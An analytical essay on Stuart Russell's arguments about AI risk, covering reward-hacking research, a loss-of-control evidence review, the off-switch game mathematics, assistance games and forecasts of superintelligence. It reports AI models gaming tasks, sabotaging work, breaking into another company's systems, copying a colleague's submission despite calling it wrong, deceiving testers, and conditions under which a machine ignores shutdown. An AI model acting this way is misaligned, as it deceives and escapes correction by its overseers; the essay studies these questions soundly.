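None of this shows that people will be unable to correct a sufficiently capable machine. Anthropic noticed what its agents had learned and corrected it by rolling back the training. The premise would hold only if a machine successfully resisted people who were trying to stop it.

Gaming might make resistance more likely if it leads to other kinds of bad behaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* compares the evidence for this. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to hack real programming tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Black's group tried to reproduce this with open models. Their models hacked consistently, but showed the wider misbehaviour only in some tests and some runs.

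Shutdown tests can also be falsely reassuring. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple safety puzzles into text, including one that checks whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Models appeared to behave safely on that puzzle, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood it. A more capable model might understand the puzzle and behave worse.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that would make AI hard to control. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a judgment of the evidence's quality, not a probability. They gave the evidence for self-preservation the same rating. They rated the evidence that models can copy themselves and keep running without help only "speculative", because the two available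 studies disagreed. Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so one might have expected them to rate the evidence as stronger.

The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and the theory concerns more capable machines. Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers may never test the most dangerous traits realistically, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to see whether it can.

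Later events have partly confirmed the episode's claim that a wrongly stated goal is dangerous in a very capable machine. Capable agents trying to get a high score have already broken into another company's systems. It is unresolved whether such an agent could do lasting damage that nobody could stop.

### Would a cleverer machine know better?

Harris raised the physicist David Deutsch's objection that a superintelligent machine would also have better ethics than people do. Russell called this a dream, but most of his reply is behind the episode's paywall.

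The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, is that knowing how to get what you want is separate from what you want. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who disagrees with Russell about the danger, accepted this point when the two debated in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker added an argument that supports Deutsch. People who need to persuade one another can't insist that only their own interests count, so reasoning together pushes them towards fairness. But that pressure comes from needing other people's cooperation, so it would not apply to a machine powerful enough to do without that cooperation.

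CheatBench includes a small example of a model identifying an action as wrong and then doing it anyway. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the work would misrepresent its abilities, "so I shouldn't look at or copy it", and opened the file in its next command.

Pinker's main objection was that the scenarios are self-refuting. A machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be stupid, he argued, and no engineer would give it power without testing it first. Even a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell replied that adding goals does not help, because any list of goals still amounts to one ranking of possible futures. In the simplest case the ranking is a weighted sum,

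U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where each g measures how far a future satisfies one goal and each w is that goal's weight. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero. Suppose a machine has 100 hours to divide between making a program pass its tests and making the code readable, and U counts only the tests. As long as another hour on the tests still gains something, the best plan spends no time on readability, however much people care about it. Russell's own example was the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to put on the list until a machine changed it.

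Russell recalled that Intel had tested billions of multiplications on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault. Testing a powerful machine's effects on the world is much harder. Pinker was right, though, that many of the famous stories assume a machine with a single crude goal. Few people in 2026 were building such a machine.

Language models have strengthened Pinker's side of the argument. The genie that takes every wish literally now looks outdated, since any good chatbot can explain that Midas did not want his daughter turned to gold. Matthew Barnett made the most careful version of this point in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to put human values into a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most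 people. He did not claim that this solved alignment.

Understanding a wish is different from pursuing it. Tax advisers know what legislators intended, and that knowledge helps them find loopholes. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic likewise distinguishes models that overlook a harm from models that recognise it and go ahead, since the two need different safeguards.

Barnett's point suggests a better design, in which another system pursues the outcomes that a language model rates highly. That would fill many of the gaps that people leave when they write goals down. But the system would also pursue outcomes that the language model rates highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one model to rate outputs and a stronger one to stand in for what people wanted. As they optimised harder for the first model's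 score, the score from the stronger model first rose and then fell.

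## What Russell and Harris said afterwards about dates, remedies and concern

How much time people have to solve these problems depends on when much more capable machines arrive. Russell has usually been reluctant to predict when, because he thinks the timing depends on inventions nobody has made yet. When interviewers pressed him, he gave estimates in lifetimes rather than years.

### When Russell expected superintelligence

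At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2015, Russell said off the record that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetimes. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that a newspaper published the remark within hours, next to pictures of Terminator robots.

In a *Q & A* (2016) on his website, Russell explained why he was reluctant to give dates. Superintelligence would take major breakthroughs that nobody could predict, and faster chips would not be enough. He told the writer Martin Ford in *Stuart J. Russell* (2018) that the missing breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". He liked to tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in a speech in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Experts have also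 been too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

When pressed, Russell told Ford that he expected AGI in "my children's lifetime", and joked that life-extending technology might stretch that quite a bit. In 2019 he gave Danny Fortson of *The Times* almost the same answer about superintelligent machines, "in my kid's lifetime", but admitted that he was probably wrong. Fortson took this to mean the next 70 or 80 years, to 2089 or 2099. That was a fair reading, because Russell also gave a figure of about 80 years in *Human Compatible*.

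Around the same time, he said "at least half a dozen significant steps" were left, according to de Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?* But he added that superintelligence could arrive overnight, and that some prominent researchers he knew expected it within five years. They were wrong, since nobody had built one by 2024.

Russell was more cautious than most of his colleagues. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. But even expert forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. When it was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was more than a century away, although a machine that is better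 and cheaper at every task could do every job.

In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell put the median expert forecast at about 2045 and called himself "a little more on the conservative side". If he meant "a little" literally, he now expected AI decades sooner than he had in 2019. But he may have been speaking loosely, because he gave no reason for expecting it sooner and said the problem is harder than people think, which is a reason to expect it later.

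The clearest shift was in Russell's level of concern after ChatGPT's release. In 2021 he had told the journalist Damian Whitworth that he felt no "visceral fear" of an existential threat from AI. When Whitworth asked again in December 2025, Russell replied, "It feels quite a lot closer." In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth mentions that GPT-4 was released between the two conversations, but doesn't quote Russell giving a reason for the change. Russell also said that chatbots "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because companies had used up the good text. He gave the AI investment bubble a 75% chance of bursting and hoped a crash would bring a decade of respite, though he still expected AGI eventually.

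The plateau did not come, and within a year public models could complete software tasks many times longer than before. Levent Alpöge had also used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The bubble had not burst by December 2026, but Russell had set no deadline. His warnings in 2026 concerned control of the technology, which he said in June that humanity was losing, as reported in *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). He does not appear to have replaced his 2019 estimate with a new date.

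Other forecasters had given much earlier dates by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

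Russell's forecast that superintelligence would arrive in his children's lifetimes is unresolved, and it covers so many years that he would deserve little credit if it came true. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, for example, the forecast would be correct, but anyone who had planned around 2089 would be off by about 60 years.

### Language, long plans and self-driving cars

Russell was more precise about what machines would learn to do. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that the 2010s had been the decade of vision and that "this decade will be the decade where we figure out language". He said it would not be perfect. He had in mind a machine that could hold a real conversation, read someone's email and help run their life as an executive assistant would.

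This was borne out in only about three years. In 2018 Russell had given Ford a stricter test, in which a machine reads a chemistry textbook and then solves real exam problems, showing how it reached the answers. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which includes written problems. Russell also wanted the machine to get its answers "for the right reasons", which is harder to establish because a model's account of its own reasoning can be false.

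Russell predicted less accurately what reading would lead to. He told Ford that once an AGI got past kindergarten reading level, it would "shoot beyond" anything people had done, because it could read every book. Language models did acquire broader knowledge than any person has, but reading was not the last ability they lacked. They could discuss quantum mechanics and still make mistakes at office work that a good employee would not make.

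Russell told the Carnegie Council that AI would not overtake human intelligence unless researchers solved several open problems: how to combine knowledge with learning, make decisions over long timescales, and build new concepts on top of old ones. He had explained to Ford why long timescales are difficult. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, could look 20 or 30 moves ahead, but typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of signals to the muscles. People manage by planning in large steps, such as "fly to Paris", and filling in the details later. Russell thought nobody understood how a machine could come up with the large steps for itself.

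Language models learned many of those large steps from text, because people constantly write down plans. By late 2026 they could carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. They also brought some progress in combining knowledge with learning, since a model can look up facts and write proofs for a logic checker. They remained weak at building up concepts over time, because a typical model's network does not change as it works, so the model has to rely on notes.

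The claim about open problems is unresolved, since AI had not overtaken people in every area by December 2026. Later events don't support his claim that the breakthroughs had nothing to do with data or faster machines. The transformer was a new idea, but turning it into GPT-4 took vastly more text and computing power. This also undermines his reason for refusing to forecast, because if progress depends partly on computing power, forecasters have something to measure.

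Russell was right to be cautious about self-driving cars. In 2018 he told Ford that "we'll be lucky" to have them within five years, and in 2020 he expected them to become real products within five to ten. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix later in 2020 and was charging for rides in San Francisco by 2023. Ford had asked about a ride across Manhattan, which was still not available in 2023.

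His caution came from a calculation about reliability. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel and should not have a serious accident in that time. A car that makes a fatal mistake once in a million seconds would kill its passenger after about 35 days of driving the same hours. Both would probably complete an hour-long demonstration without an accident, so a successful demonstration does not show that a car is as reliable as the taxi driver.

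### The doubt about deep learning

Russell returned to Harris's podcast on 7 March 2023 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Harris (2023), in *The Trouble with AI*, lists the limits of deep learning among the topics of episode 312. Summify's *The Trouble with AI*, a machine-written summary, reports doubt that deep learning leads to AGI, but attributes it to the discussion as a whole. Russell had made this argument in 2018, so it is reasonable to attribute the doubt to him, but not any particular wording of it.

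The argument is about circuits and programs. A neural network is a circuit, in which numbers pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas a program can repeat a step as many times as necessary. Russell told Ford that payroll software written as a circuit would be billions of pages long. After companies had spent trillions on AI, he still called programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits" in an interview that Stellar Moments summarises.

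In Go, for example, stones of one colour form a group if they are connected through neighbouring stones. A short program can find any group by moving from neighbour to neighbour until none are left. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps, so it may learn to recognise common groups without learning the general rule. In February 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling its groups without the program detecting the danger.

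The argument is weaker against a model that writes out its reasoning. Such a model runs its network again for every word and can read what it has already written, so it can repeat a step many times. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that enough written steps remove much of the limit in principle. A model can also write an ordinary program and run it. Russell's point still applies to a single pass through the network. Whether deep learning leads to AGI is unresolved.

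### The assistance game

Russell's proposed remedy for badly stated goals is a machine that does not assume it knows the goal. He summarised it for the World Economic Forum in three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. He uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of all possible futures, most of which nobody could write down. The assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea, in which a human and a machine get the same reward but only the human knows what earns it.

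Russell gave the Carnegie Council an example from image recognition. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, an error far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. But developers usually train such systems to minimize the number of errors, as if all were equally bad. With 20,000 categories, there are about 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has written down how bad each one is. A system that was uncertain how bad an error would be could ask, or refuse to label a risky picture.

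*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A machine can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judged correctly would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine does better by letting the person switch it off because the person knows whether the action is good.

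Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

10 × 0.6 × (1 − e) − 10 × 0.4 × e = 6 − 10e

At a 10% error rate, deferring is worth 5 and still easily beats acting. At 40% the two are equal, and above that the machine does better by ignoring the person.

The limit of 40% is the machine's own chance of being wrong about the action. In general, if the machine thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least a half, deferring is better only while e is below 1 − p. A machine that is 99% sure the action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If its confidence is justified, ignoring the person does no harm on average. But people most need the switch when the machine is confident and wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine can ignore shutdown commands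 if its programmers gave it the wrong starting beliefs about what people might want.

Russell therefore went too far when he told de Quetteville that his principles are "guarantees that the software is beneficial to you". The off-switch proof applies only to a machine with the right kind of uncertainty. Russell himself has also pointed out that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them, as he believes social media algorithms do when they make users more predictable. He told the World Economic Forum that moral philosophy has no good answer to whether a machine should serve the person someone is now or the one they will become.

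For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny artificial worlds. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, presented a larger one in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals the player has. The assistant uses neural networks to predict what the player will do and which results the player wants, then plans under that uncertainty. It beat assistants that used standard reinforcement learning or imitated people, and human players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This was real progress, but the player's only goal is a building, and nothing in the game can do lasting harm.

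No leading laboratory is known to train its main models in this way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also involves learning what people prefer, using their ratings of a model's answers. But training then pushes the model towards a high score as if the score were right, which removes the uncertainty about those preferences. In a 2023 podcast for the World Economic Forum, Russell compared the method to telling a dog "Bad dog" and hoping that it learns.

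The laboratories knew about the alternative. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, went on to lead AI safety work at Google DeepMind. In 2019 Russell told Fortson his guess was that within ten years people would say they had always thought about AI his way. That period runs until 2029, but in December 2025 he told Whitworth that the path to safe superintelligence is "not the path we're following".

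### "About time"

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (October 2026).

Russell's reasoning, as the Ukrainian news site Internetua summarised it, was close to what he had said for years, although the headline makes him sound as if he had given up. He thinks perfect alignment is unattainable, meaning that nobody can build a machine that knows exactly what people want and then leave it to work alone. He regretted introducing the term in 2014 because it encourages people to aim for perfect alignment. A machine in an assistance game does not need to be perfectly aligned, because it keeps learning and accepts correction.

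Russell also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wanted governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. He had suggested a standard to Whitworth, arguing that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Company leaders had put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, so he concluded that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. His numbers fit a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, or 0.1% a year. If the same risk were spread over ten years, AI would exceed his limit by ten times as much.

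Ordinary testing could not show that a system meets such a standard, because being 95% confident that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million would require roughly 300 million years of combined operation without a disaster. A regulator would need a proof about how the system behaves, and nobody can yet provide one for a large language model. Russell proposes an equally ambitious method of enforcement, in which chips check whether software is safe before running it.

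### Whether concern grew

Harris predicted in 2016 that concern about AI would grow. The conversation also included the claim that computer scientists dismissed this concern, which was only partly accurate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell drafted an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. However, people could sign the letter without believing that AI might escape human control.

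Grace's 2016 survey is a better test because the researchers responded to a short version of Russell's own argument. About 70% said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

The most visible change came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Russell, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. Hinton said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

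People who sign a statement are not a random sample of their field. Surveys of researchers show that their priorities changed more than their beliefs. The typical researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, in 2016 and again in a much larger survey in 2023. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from about half to 70%. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

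The prediction has proved correct, though public concern jumped rather than rising steadily. By 2026 the argument had reached national politics. On 16 September, Hinton warned US senators at a briefing that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). Two days earlier, President Donald Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

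Computer scientists still disagreed about the danger, but fewer dismissed it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they doubt that AI will transform society as fast as its capabilities improve.
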